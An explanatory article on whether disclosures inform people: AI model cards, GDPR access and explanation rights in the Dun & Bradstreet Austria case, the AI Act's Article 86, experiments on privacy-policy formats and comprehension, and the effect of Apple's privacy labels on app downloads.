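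Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts a redesigned card with a short summary of the model's purpose, less jargon, definitions, warnings, and a box where people could type their own sentences and see the result. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. They credited the layout and the chance to try examples more often than the language. Some still found the card overwhelming, and the sections on ethics and unintended uses remained hard to act on. A little technical knowledge can also mislead a reader, as when one analyst read "bias" in its statistical sense and thought it had nothing to do with discrimination.

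Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 Meta system cards explaining how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, videos and search results. The cards are meant to be readable for general users, and cover which signals the systems use and how people can change what they see. They are examples of system cards that aren't technical reports, though ordinary users may not find or understand them.

### "They were never meant for lay readers"

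Developers can fairly reply that a model card is a working document for specialists. One of Crisan and colleagues' experts called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer", and another insisted on keeping its fixed format so that readers can compare models. Engineers need the card's exact test results and dataset names, just as they need the technical detail in source code. Specialists who read either can raise the alarm on the public's behalf.

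That reply is mostly sound, but if model cards and code are for specialists, publishing them doesn't inform users, and a firm can't cite them as proof that the public knows what its products do. Musk addressed his announcement that "you can see us struggle" to everyone on X, and very few of them can read the code.

The reply also assumes that specialists get what they need. Missing weights and empty limitations sections hurt auditors more than lay readers, who were unlikely to look for them. The readership of model cards has also grown since researchers proposed them in 2018. The analysts in the interviews were choosing and using models at work, so the cards were failing people who had good reason to rely on them.

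Notices about adverts and posts exist only to inform the person looking at the screen, so platforms can't defend them as written for experts. Simpler wording would do little to fix a notice that leaves out the platform's own role in what the user sees or gives a false reason for it. For AI products, a developer could keep the technical card and add a page for users on what the product is for, how often it gets things wrong on common tasks, and what it does with their data. Most of the information on error rates should already be in the card.

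## What does a person learn by asking about their own data or a decision about them?

Notices about feeds and adverts give many people the same few reasons, but Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a firm for a copy of their own data. If software alone made a decision with serious effects on them, such as refusing credit, the firm must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". These answers can reveal things that no privacy policy contains, but they can also be incomplete or untrue.

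### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the result. The company argued in court that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her any more than it already had, but it lost in October 2019.

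The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the explanation given to a woman who had been refused a contract. She received a score and a statement that the scoring company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Plainer wording wouldn't have helped her, because the explanation didn't match the decision.

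She won in court but didn't get a better explanation, because Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

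In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025.

### What the firm has to explain

The Court reasoned that the right exists to help people affected by an automated decision give their point of view and contest the outcome. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons, so the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the firm used it.

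The judges compared how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian one uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so an explanation must be both useful and clear enough for the person to follow.

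On that basis, it isn't enough to send someone a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough in this case.

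### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan and sends the formula:

> Score = 520 + 0.04a + 5b − 45c. We accept applicants who score 600 or more.

The applicant can't use this formula until the lender says what the letters mean. If *a* is monthly income in euros, *b* is years at the current address and *c* is the number of missed payments in the past 12 months, and the lender has recorded 2,000, 1 and 1, the score is 520 + 80 + 5 − 45 = 560. Someone comfortable with algebra could then check the sum, spot a wrong entry and work out what would have changed the result. A debt adviser might well prefer this version, but most applicants wouldn't, and many real scoring models are far more complicated.

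The lender could give a generic reason instead:

> We considered your income, address and payment history and found that your creditworthiness was insufficient.

This is easy to read, but the applicant can't tell which factor counted against them or whether the lender had its facts right. They could ask for a copy of their data and check all of it. Otherwise they can only reply that they are creditworthy, which gives the lender nothing specific to reconsider.

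The third version says what would have altered the outcome:

> Our records show that you missed one payment in the past 12 months. If you hadn't missed it, we would have accepted you. We would also have accepted you if your income had been €3,000 a month instead of €2,000, or if you had lived at your address for nine years instead of one.

Removing the missed payment adds 45 points and either of the other changes adds 40, so any one of these changes would have made up the applicant's 40-point shortfall. If they made the payment on time, they can send proof, ask the lender to correct the record and contest the decision on that basis. If they did miss it, they know to apply again once it is more than 12 months old. The explanation saves them from having to work this out from the formula.

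This version's weakness is that the lender chooses which changes to mention. An income of €2,500 and five years at the address would also have been enough (520 + 100 + 25 − 45 = 600), as would many other combinations. If the lender had mentioned only income, the applicant would have had no reason to check the missed payment.

A lender might also leave out the most revealing change. The Austrian expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data that might have affected the customer's score. An applicant who is told "we would have accepted you if you were ten years older" can't act on that, but can object to it. Regulators could require firms to report every factor that would have reversed the decision on its own, including those the applicant can't change.

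### Trade secrets and false explanations

The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if firms could give false explanations that nobody could check. Anyone with access to the scoring system could easily test a claim that different data would change the result, for example by entering no missed payments. But the applicant doesn't have that access, and the firm may say that the system is a trade secret.

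The Court of Justice ruled that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of scores presumably would. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule because the interests must be weighed in each case. The person should still learn something.

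This division of labour is sensible because the applicant gets an explanation they can use, and someone competent to read the formula can check that the explanation is true. But the process is slow. By the time of the ruling, more than five years had passed since the customer first won, and her case still had to go back to the court in Vienna.

A plain explanation also gives away much less than a formula. From the third letter above, a competitor could work out that €1,000 of monthly income counts as much as eight more years at an address, so one year is worth €125 a month. They couldn't work out the pass mark or how many points an applicant loses for a missed payment. Someone who collected many letters could reconstruct more of the system, but a lender would find it hard to argue that one letter to one applicant exposes its business.

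### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. In the Austrian case, that organisation would probably have been the phone operator.

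The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone, while Article 86 covers any decision based on the system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But Article 86 applies only to "high-risk" systems, most of which the Act lists by use in an annex. They include credit checks, according to the law firm COBALT, and certain uses in recruitment and education. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that these limits, and the overlap with the GDPR, may leave the new right with little practical effect.

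It is unclear how useful the right in Article 86 of the AI Act is at the moment. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave its start date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act begins to apply. In July 2026, the European Union published an amendment that left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the main rules for the high-risk uses listed in the annex to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk.

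Article 86 therefore already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not yet apply. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which already exists. Until a court settles this, people are safer relying on the GDPR.

Under the amendment, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps its old scoring system unchanged therefore apparently won't owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, even after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

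### Copies of personal data

Most people who ask a firm for their data aren't contesting anything. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, surveyed 400 people, 100 each from Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Nearly 72% knew they could ask for a copy of their data, but only 29% had done so. About half of those who had asked did so out of curiosity, and a fifth to take part in research. The respondents came from a website that recruits for online studies, so the general public probably makes fewer requests.

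The researchers examined the copies of users' data that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube provide. Between October and December 2024, they ran automated accounts that watched 20 to 25 short videos in each of nearly thirty sessions per platform, and logged everything the accounts did. They then requested the accounts' data and compared it with the logs. They also collected copies from 80 real users in eight countries.

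TikTok's copy included every video the automated accounts had watched, and YouTube's had 99.5% of them. Instagram's left out all the videos watched in Reels, its short-video feed, although it included the accounts' likes on those videos. YouTube provided a viewing history going back to the account's creation, while Instagram provided one or two weeks. TikTok gave some users about six months and others about 15, even within the same country. Nothing in the files explained these limits, so an Instagram user could easily conclude that the company had recorded only two weeks of viewing.

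The files still contained information that users could hardly have found any other way. Instagram listed advertisers that had used data about the person to reach them, and showed whether the data came from a customer list, an earlier interaction such as a website visit, or a visit to a shop. Instagram and TikTok listed the person's activity on other companies' sites and apps, such as searches and purchases, as well as interests each platform had inferred.

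But none of the three platforms' files explained why a person had seen a particular advert. They also didn't properly explain why the platform collected each type of data, how long it would keep it and who else received it, all of which Article 15 requires. None came with a guide to what the entries meant. YouTube did put a "Why is this here?" note beside videos in the viewing history, but it said only that the watch history setting was on. Users could learn from this which setting to change, but the note didn't explain what YouTube does with the record.

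### What "concise" means in four countries

The GDPR's plain-language duty covers the copies of personal data that people request, but the law doesn't define "concise", "transparent" or "intelligible". Karnam and colleagues asked 400 people what they expected, used software to group similar answers, and picked out the main themes.

People took "concise" to mean that the file should put the important data first, summarise it and arrange it clearly. Some in France, Italy and Spain also wanted it to be short, while the Germans cared about how informative it was, whatever its length. People in all four countries took "transparent" to mean that the firm should disclose everything it had collected, and some also expected it to give its reasons for collecting the data. They took "intelligible" to mean easy to understand and free of technical or legal jargon, with an explanation of how and why the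 firm had collected the data. Some Germans added that the file should be available in the reader's own language, and some Italians wanted charts or other visuals. People didn't distinguish "intelligible" from "clear and plain language", which the law lists separately.

The researchers then showed participants the three platforms' files without the companies' names and asked them to rank the files on each requirement. Each question went to 200 people. The table shows the share who put each platform's complete file first.

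| Requirement | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and plain language | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Intelligible | 63% | About 18% | About 18% |
| Transparent | 46% | 19% | 35% |
| Concise | 43% | 35% | 22% |

Instagram's file ranked first for transparency even though it was the only one to leave out Reels and covered the shortest period. Readers can judge whether a file looks complete, but only a separate log of the accounts' activity showed that this one wasn't. The rankings also don't measure whether people understood any of the files, because the best of three confusing files would still rank first.

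Karnam and colleagues argue that the law's demands for concise and transparent files conflict, so no file can fully meet both. The votes on the complete files don't support this, because Instagram won on both conciseness and transparency. The votes on 13 separate types of data, such as search history and login records, support it better. TikTok's version won on conciseness for nine of them and on transparency for none. Germans mostly rated Instagram the most concise, while people in the other three countries mostly chose TikTok, so the same file could satisfy readers in Germany but not in Spain.

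The conflict is easier to manage if people can choose how much to see. In another survey, the researchers asked 120 people what they wanted to learn from their data and collected 1,569 responses. Most were requests for an overview, such as which channels they watched most or when they were most active. Another 17.5% were about why the platform collected the data, how long it kept it, who could see it and how to control it. About 9% were about what a particular entry meant.

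The researchers built Know Your Data, a free browser extension that requests the files and displays them as a summary, as the raw data in plainer language, or with an explanation of each entry. To answer the questions about purposes and retention, they had to collect information from the platforms' privacy pages, though the platforms could have included it in the files.

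## Does plainer presentation improve understanding?

Know Your Data rests on the idea that people understand information better in a plainer form. Researchers have tested that idea on privacy policies by presenting them with simpler wording, tables, pictures and new layouts. People usually find the new version less tiring, but they often answer questions about the policy no better than people who read the original.

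### One policy in six designs

In the closest test of how a policy's design affects understanding, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 American parents of children aged three to eight to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. Every parent got the same privacy policy of roughly 1,100 words in one of six designs, then answered six multiple-choice questions without looking back at it. The pass mark was 80%, or five right answers.

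Some designs highlighted the important passages, and two of them also had short explanations in simpler language alongside. One design followed the plain policy with seven illustrated slides, each with a question about the app and its answer. Timed pages split the policy into six parts and kept each on the screen for at least five seconds. In three designs, parents who failed could review the material and try once more.

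| Design | Median reading time | Passed first time | Passed by the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% | No second attempt |
| Highlighted text | 8 seconds | 19.1% | No second attempt |
| Highlighted text with explanations | 39 seconds | 20.8% | 35% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 seconds | 41.7% | 54% |
| Timed pages, highlighted | 55 seconds | 30.6% | No second attempt |
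| Timed pages, highlighted, with explanations | 51 seconds | 14.5% | 44% |

The slides had the highest first-attempt pass rate, at 41.7%, but no design beat plain text by a statistically significant margin after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Six designs make 15 pairs. If all the designs were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 15 independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

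Comparing 15 pairs of designs raises the risk that at least one gap will look significant by chance, so the researchers used the Holm correction. It compares the smallest p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two designs were equally good) with 0.05 / 15, the next smallest with 0.05 / 14, and so on. The gap between the slides and plain text has a p-value of about 0.01, which would be significant on its own but is above 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Only the gap between the slides and the worst design, the timed pages with explanations, remained significant after the correction.

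The slides may still work. Ma and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences in average scores across all six designs, so comparing pass rates between two groups of fewer than 50 people could easily miss a real benefit. If the gap held up in a larger study, about 24 more parents in every 100 would pass. But parents given the slides had seen the main terms twice before the quiz, so repetition could explain some of the gain.

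The simpler-language explanations are this experiment's closest test of plainer wording, and they did not help on the first attempt. Adding them to the highlighted text raised the pass rate by less than two points, and on the timed pages the rate was lower with them than without them.

The reading times suggest why. A 1,100-word policy takes nearly five minutes to read at 238 words a minute, but half of the parents who saw plain text spent ten seconds or less on it, so most of their right answers must have come from common sense. Better wording can't help someone who doesn't read it. More time on the page isn't enough either. Parents spent 51 seconds on the timed pages with explanations, which had the lowest pass rate of all.

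The hardest question in every design was how the firm would settle a dispute. The policy required arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and only 32.4% of parents picked the answer that described it. Far more parents (78.2%) correctly answered how to delete their child's data, but that answer is easier to guess.

### Failing the quiz and agreeing anyway

Of the 113 parents who failed and tried again, 75 (66.4%) improved their score, but only 29 reached the pass mark. Some of the improvement probably came from eliminating wrong answers. The researchers told parents which answers were wrong, and five of the six questions had four options, so a parent guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. Parents corrected 45% to 52% of their wrong answers, depending on the design, so they seem to have learned something, although they also changed some right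 answers to wrong ones.

Parents in these three designs could consent only if they passed the quiz, and 84 of the 151 (56%) still failed on their second attempt. A firm that adopted this rule would have to turn away more than half of its customers or make the quiz easier. The rule would also annoy people, since 44% of the parents who saw the timed pages with explanations found the time it took a burden, compared with 17% of those who saw plain text. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers counted only people who finished the study.

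In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their quiz score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3% (107 of 110) consented, as did 96.9% (31 of 32) of those who passed. A firm therefore can't tell from a person's consent whether they understood anything.

These parents did not necessarily agree blindly. The researchers had shown them the right answers before they decided, the decision was hypothetical, and the policy was fairly benign. KidsZone promised to ask parents before collecting a child's personal information and to delete it on request, so a parent who fully understood the policy could reasonably have agreed.

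The FTC's workshop summary *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016) describes an experiment by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that had a similar result. After an unrelated study, participants received a sheet about their privacy rights and payment, with instructions to sign it and to add their initials if they wanted to hear about future paid studies. Everyone signed, but people who got the sheet at their desk were much more likely to add their initials than those who got it at the payment window, which suggests that many at the window had signed without reading.

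### Tables, animations and folding sections

Other formats have also reduced readers' effort without improving their understanding much. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) tested a format that newspapers use for long features, in which pictures and captions appear step by step as the reader scrolls. Icons representing the kinds of data the firm collects moved across the screen towards advertisers, public authorities and other possible recipients. The full policy stayed visible alongside.

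Researchers showed 454 people in Britain the European privacy policy of either OpenAI or TikTok in one of five formats. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on the policy, then judged whether eight statements were true or false with it still open.

| Format | Correct answers | Mental effort (1 to 5) | Average time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.6% | 3.47 | 245 seconds |
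| Table, like a nutrition label | 78.1% | 2.79 | 279 seconds |
| Table with a link to the full policy | 75.6% | 2.82 | 281 seconds |
| Scrolling story | 75.5% | 2.85 | 239 seconds |
| Interactive chart | 72.7% | 2.91 | 328 seconds |

With every format, people scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so they did learn something, but scores hardly differed between formats. The researchers compared each format with the scrolling story, and only the table produced reliably higher scores, by 2.5 percentage points. Plain text stood out as taking more effort. People found it more tiring, less enjoyable and less clear than the scrolling story, yet got almost as many answers right. They could consult the policy as they answered, so the quiz tested finding facts more than remembering them. Plain text is fairly good for that, because anyone can search a page for a word.

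Participants also disliked having to hover over the table to see the details. Some took this as a sign of concealment, and one person who saw TikTok's table wrote that it "felt like it was trying to hide things".

Whose policy people read affected their understanding far more than the format did. The researchers estimate that someone using the scrolling story would answer about 61% of the factual questions correctly for OpenAI and 88% for TikTok, even though TikTok's policy is more than twice as long. The statements were the same for both firms but could be true for one and false for the other, so they may have been harder for OpenAI. The researchers conclude that changing the format is not enough on its own, and think that vague or conditional wording in the policy itself may limit how much any format can help.

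Layout alone had a similar effect on how people felt. Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mostly students, as they signed up for an imaginary social network. Its 2,000-word policy appeared as continuous text, as folding sections, or as folding sections with a one-sentence preview of each. Participants were most satisfied with the folding sections without previews, although they skipped around most in that layout. They averaged 63% on a quiz, with no significant difference between layouts.

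People who looked at the text for longer did somewhat better on the quiz (correlation 0.33), with looking time accounting for about 11% of the variation in scores. Looking longer may not have caused even that much of the variation, since people who care about privacy probably read for longer and know more to begin with. The study had only about 16 people for each layout, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference in understanding between layouts.

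### Misreading a short, clear policy

Even a privacy policy that fits in a small table can mislead people. Korunovska, Kamleitner and Spiekermann (2020), in *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension*, invited 214 Austrian Facebook users to join an invented social network called Coffee Shop. Its policy was a small table with a little text, showing who owned users' data and who could see, use or sell it. People in an earlier test had rated the policy clear and easy to understand.

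The researchers showed 175 of the participants one of four versions of the table, which differed in whether the public could see users' data and whether the network could sell it. Immediately afterwards, these participants filled in a blank copy and could go back to check. Only 53% got all of it right.

The errors tended to favour the firm. Of the people whose table showed that the network would sell their data, 35% ticked that it wouldn't. Only 7% made the opposite mistake. Careless errors should have been about equally common in both directions, as mistakes about who could see the data roughly were. Unlike the misread terms in privacy labels, these errors can't be blamed on jargon, because the table contained none.

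Korunovska and colleagues suggest that people either saw what they hoped to see or took the firm's openness as a sign that it had nothing to hide. The invitation had described the network as having a "very clear, simple, and TRANSPARENT PRIVACY POLICY", so participants had some reason to expect a favourable policy.

### Plain English and trust

Firms that write plainly seem to gain trust. In five studies, Tari Dagogo-Jack and Tim Samples of the University of Georgia showed people a company's terms of use with or without short plain-English summaries. According to the Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?*, people who saw the summaries trusted the company more and were more willing to share personal information with it.

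Dagogo-Jack distinguishes two effects of plain language. The first is symbolic, in that people feel a company is on their side when it explains its terms, because most companies don't bother. The second comes from what the summary tells them. Someone who reads "We can use your data however we want, and you can't sue us" may trust the company less than if they had never got through the legal version. The researchers therefore call plain language a "double-edged sword". They also warn of "privacy washing", in which friendly summaries make people feel safe with a firm whose practices haven't changed.

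The danger depends on how many people take in the friendly tone but not the facts. Suppose two apps add similar summaries, and one sells its users' data while the other doesn't. The friendly tone raises trust in both. Readers who absorb the facts will then lower their trust in the app that sells data. But if 35 in every 100 misread the sale, as they did with Coffee Shop, those 35 will wrongly trust both apps equally, and will be more willing to hand over their data than if the app that sells it had published an off-putting legal text.

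People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. In the KidsZone experiment, 85% of parents said afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms, but only 24% had passed the quiz on the first attempt. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since many had by then seen the right answers or tried again. Xiao and colleagues found that people reported reading all three layouts with about the same care, although the eye-tracker recorded clear differences. They warn that a pleasant interface can give people a false sense of understanding. A firm that only asks customers whether its new policy is clear may therefore get positive answers from people who have not understood it.

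### The case for simplifying

Omri Ben-Shahar, a University of Chicago law professor who has long argued that mandatory disclosure fails, takes the most sceptical view. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested recommended ways of simplifying privacy notices, as well as boxes warning of the practices people would least expect. None of the techniques informed people better or changed their behaviour, according to the conclusion quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note on the paper, also titled *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). Ben-Shahar (2017) later told a US congressional committee that simplification had been "tried for decades and failed".

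Readers might expect that result from a known sceptic. The two professors worried about this too, and sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. This made it harder to adjust the argument to fit the results.

Other experiments have found more benefit from simplification. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) reviewed earlier research and concluded that shortening terms, simplifying them and presenting them visually could all raise understanding in laboratory settings. The British government then funded six online experiments, described in the team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms*. According to the OECD, people understood more when key terms appeared as frequently asked questions, and when a pop-up explained the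 relevant part of the privacy policy as they filled in each box of a form.

Simpler wording also helped, but the OECD lists the gain as confirmed only for people with less education. This is the best argument for simplifying, because these readers understand the least to begin with, and an average across all readers can hide their gains. About 12% of KidsZone parents with no education beyond high school passed the quiz on their first try, compared with 32% of those with graduate degrees, although privacy law is meant to benefit both groups.

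The earlier experiments on nested clauses and irrelevant items also support simplifying disclosures, but their participants read with some care because the researchers asked them to. So simplification probably helps people who read a disclosure but does little to get others to read it.

Shortening a document can also reduce understanding of what is left out. The OECD notes that summary tables improved understanding of the terms they included but could have this effect on those they omitted, presumably because people took the summary to be complete. Summaries that people had to click to expand were worse than a plain paragraph. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms* (2019), a guide for businesses, lists both shorter terms and simpler language as techniques with mixed evidence.

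In one project in the FTC's summary, researchers asked people with asthma which sentences of a 17-page consent form for a drug trial mattered to their decision, and used the answers to write a five-page form. In a test with 76 patients, those who read the short form felt more engaged than those who read the long one, but knew the same amount.

In the other project, researchers shortened the privacy policy of a wearable fitness device by removing practices that most people could already guess. One version dropped practices that 85% of people knew, and a shorter one dropped those that 70% knew. Readers of the shortest version were significantly less aware of the company's practices than readers of the other versions. Removing a practice that 70% of people can guess withholds it from the 30% who can't. People also spent no less time reading the shortest version.

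### Testing a disclosure on readers

Since it is hard to predict which changes will help, regulators advise firms to test their disclosures on the people who will read them. Researchers at the FTC's workshop recommended first deciding what the disclosure is for and how to measure its success, then testing it against a control version on people from the intended audience. They considered comprehension tests and interviews more reliable than readability scores, and advised against relying on people's own accounts. In a study of a warning in an allergy drug advert, for example, 80% of participants said they had read at least half of it, but eye-tracking showed that most hadn't read it.

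A good test of understanding also makes people apply the information. Firms that sell over-the-counter medicines in the United States give participants a scenario, such as a person with a particular condition, and ask whether that person should take the drug. They set the highest pass rates for the facts that matter most to health, and usually make sure that 20 to 30% of participants have low literacy. The same method would suit a privacy notice, where a test could ask "You have closed your account. Can the company still sell your location history?" rather than "Do you understand how we use your data?"

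A new American mortgage form shows how thoroughly a disclosure can be tested. Designers refined it through 18 rounds of interviews in English and Spanish, then had 858 people in 20 places use either the old form or the new one to answer questions and choose between loans. A small firm can't afford that, but it can try out its disclosure on a few dozen people in a café. Susan Kleimann, who worked on the mortgage form, told the workshop that "it is better to test any way than to not test".

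Few of the disclosures in this section would meet the American standard for safety symbols, which requires 85% of people to understand a symbol and no more than 5% to misread it dangerously. With the best KidsZone design, 42% of parents passed the quiz. Of the Coffee Shop users who should have seen that their data would be sold, 35% thought it wouldn't be, seven times the permitted rate. A symbol conveys one idea, so it would be unfair to demand 85% for a whole policy. But the 5% limit seems reasonable for a single fact as important as whether a firm sells personal data.

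The OECD suggests that governments could go further with "performance-based regulation", which would require a business to show that its customers know the key facts but let it choose how to tell them. The advantage over rules about wording is that a firm could no longer comply by publishing a clear paragraph that nobody reads. But a firm that wrote its own quiz to test customers' knowledge would have an incentive to ask easy questions, so a regulator would have to set the questions or at least approve them.

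### When the practice is complicated

Simpler words are not enough when the practice itself is complicated. The OECD gives personalised pricing as an example of information that is inherently complex. Many data practices are hard to describe for a more ordinary reason, which is that they depend on a lot of conditions. Take an invented one:

> We share your location with advertisers if you are over 18, live outside the EU, have left the "Partners" setting on and have opened the app in the past month.

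The sentence uses familiar words and is easy to follow, but the reader still has to check four conditions, one of which requires finding a setting. A real policy might have a similar list for each type of data and each recipient. Splitting the sentence up or adding icons won't reduce the number of conditions.

The firm already knows the answers, though. It has the user's age, country, settings and last visit, so it could work out which case applies and show the result:

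> We are sharing your location with advertisers. Turn this off.

This notice answers the user's question more than it simplifies the policy. The OECD reports that personalised messages made people more likely to open a disclosure and better at understanding it. It also reports that people remembered more of an app's privacy notice if they saw it while using the app than if they saw it in the app store. Lawyers, regulators and anyone who wants to know what would happen if they moved to another country or turned 18 would still need the full policy.

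A personalised notice can't include things the firm doesn't know, such as what an advertiser will do with the location data or what another company's software will infer from it. The firm could say so plainly: "Once advertisers have your location, we can't control who they pass it to." If it finds that sentence too alarming to publish, it can share the data with fewer companies and forbid them by contract to pass it on, which will also be simpler to explain.

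## Do disclosures change what people do?

People who understand a notice don't necessarily act on it. Parents who passed the KidsZone quiz agreed to the app's policy about as often as those who failed. The best evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from Apple's App Store, where apps seem to have lost downloads after their privacy labels appeared. Studies of simplified notices, chatbot settings and price notices have found much less evidence of this.

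### Downloads after the privacy label

Apple began requiring privacy labels on 14 December 2020, but developers had to add one only when they next updated their app, so labels appeared at different times. Google's app store had no similar labels until 2022. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, used this difference to compare the iPhone and Android versions of the same apps before and after the labels appeared.

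The study's main sample was 7,692 apps available on both kinds of phone, drawn from the 10,000 most downloaded apps in the United States in 2020. The study used weekly estimates of downloads and revenue from January 2020 to August 2021, which the firm Sensor Tower calculates from app store rankings and figures that some developers share.

The iPhone and Android versions of an app usually offer the same service and probably collect similar data. Subtracting the change on Android from the change on iPhones, a method called difference-in-differences, therefore removes the effect of anything common to both, such as a lockdown.

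After the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone version fell by 12.9% relative to the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 14.0%. The researchers reported these falls as 14% and 15% because they read changes in logarithms (−0.138 for downloads and −0.151 for revenue) as percentages. Sampling error matters more than this approximation, as the true fall in downloads could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

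iPhone downloads can rise and still fall relative to Android downloads. If an app's weekly downloads rise from 10,000 to 12,000 on Android and from 10,000 to 10,320 on iPhone, the iPhone version has lost 14% relative to Android, because 10,320 / 12,000 = 0.86. The study estimated a similar pattern after allowing for general trends, with about 22% more downloads of Android versions after the label date than before, and about 7% more of iPhone versions.

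The table shows which apps lost most, with the estimates converted to exact percentages.

| Type of app | Change in downloads relative to Android | Change in revenue relative to Android |
|---|---|---|
| All apps that published a label | −13% | −14% |
| Apps that collect data to track users | −15% | −18% |
| Apps that don't | −6% (not significant) | −9% |
| Top tenth of their category by market share | −8% | −13% |
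| Other apps | −13% | −14% |

Apps that collected "Data Used to Track You", about 60% of those with labels, lost more than twice as many downloads as the rest. The most popular apps lost fewer downloads than others, probably because they are harder to replace, as a social network is for someone whose friends use it. The difference between popular and other apps was only on the edge of statistical significance, and there was almost no such difference in revenue.

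Bian and colleagues also conclude that people objected more to intrusive uses of data, such as advertising, than to uses that an app needs in order to work. The download results support this only weakly, because the estimated effect of collecting data for personalisation (−0.040) was nearly identical to that of collecting it for the app's basic functions (−0.039), although only the first was statistically significant. The revenue results support it better, because collecting data for outside advertising had about ten times the effect of collecting it for basic functions.

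Downloads of the apps that collected the most data fell by around 20% in the United States and Canada and 12% in Britain, but people in Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Russia did not react strongly. This ranking of countries isn't reliable, because France had the strongest reaction when the researchers compared the same 1,284 apps in all ten countries they studied. In that comparison, apps that collected little data gained downloads in every country, which is consistent with some people switching to them.

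Investors reacted too. In the six months after a company's most popular app got its label, its shares returned between 5.7% and 8.2% less than standard models of the stock market predicted. Companies that collected more than the median number of data types did 6 to 7 percentage points worse than the others. But share prices started to fall only about 40 days after the labels appeared. The researchers attributed the delay to investors being slow to notice the labels or unsure how customers would respond.

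### Labels or the tracking prompt?

On 26 April 2021, during the study, Apple also began requiring apps on iPhones with the latest software to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The question appears when someone opens the app, and tracking stays off unless they agree. By February 2022, only 18% of the people who had seen the question allowed tracking.

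Bian and colleagues' data run to August 2021, so for an app that got its label in December 2020, about half of the post-label period also came after the tracking prompt. In *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*, a set of slides discussing the study, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2023) asked how much of the labels' apparent effect was due to the prompt.

People see the prompt only after they have installed an app, so it can't have put them off downloading that app. But Jin points out that the prompt made it harder for advertisers to tell which adverts had worked. Developers who could no longer measure their iPhone adverts may have spent more on Android. That would widen the gap between the two versions even if nobody read a label, and it would probably also hurt the apps that track users the most, which is the pattern Bian and colleagues found.

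The timing helps separate the two explanations. Downloads of apps that track users began falling relative to Android in the week the label appeared. Around 300 to 500 apps a day were getting labels in the second half of December 2020, four months before the prompt. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the labels had arrived one or two years earlier and found no effect, so seasonal patterns and ordinary app updates don't explain the fall.

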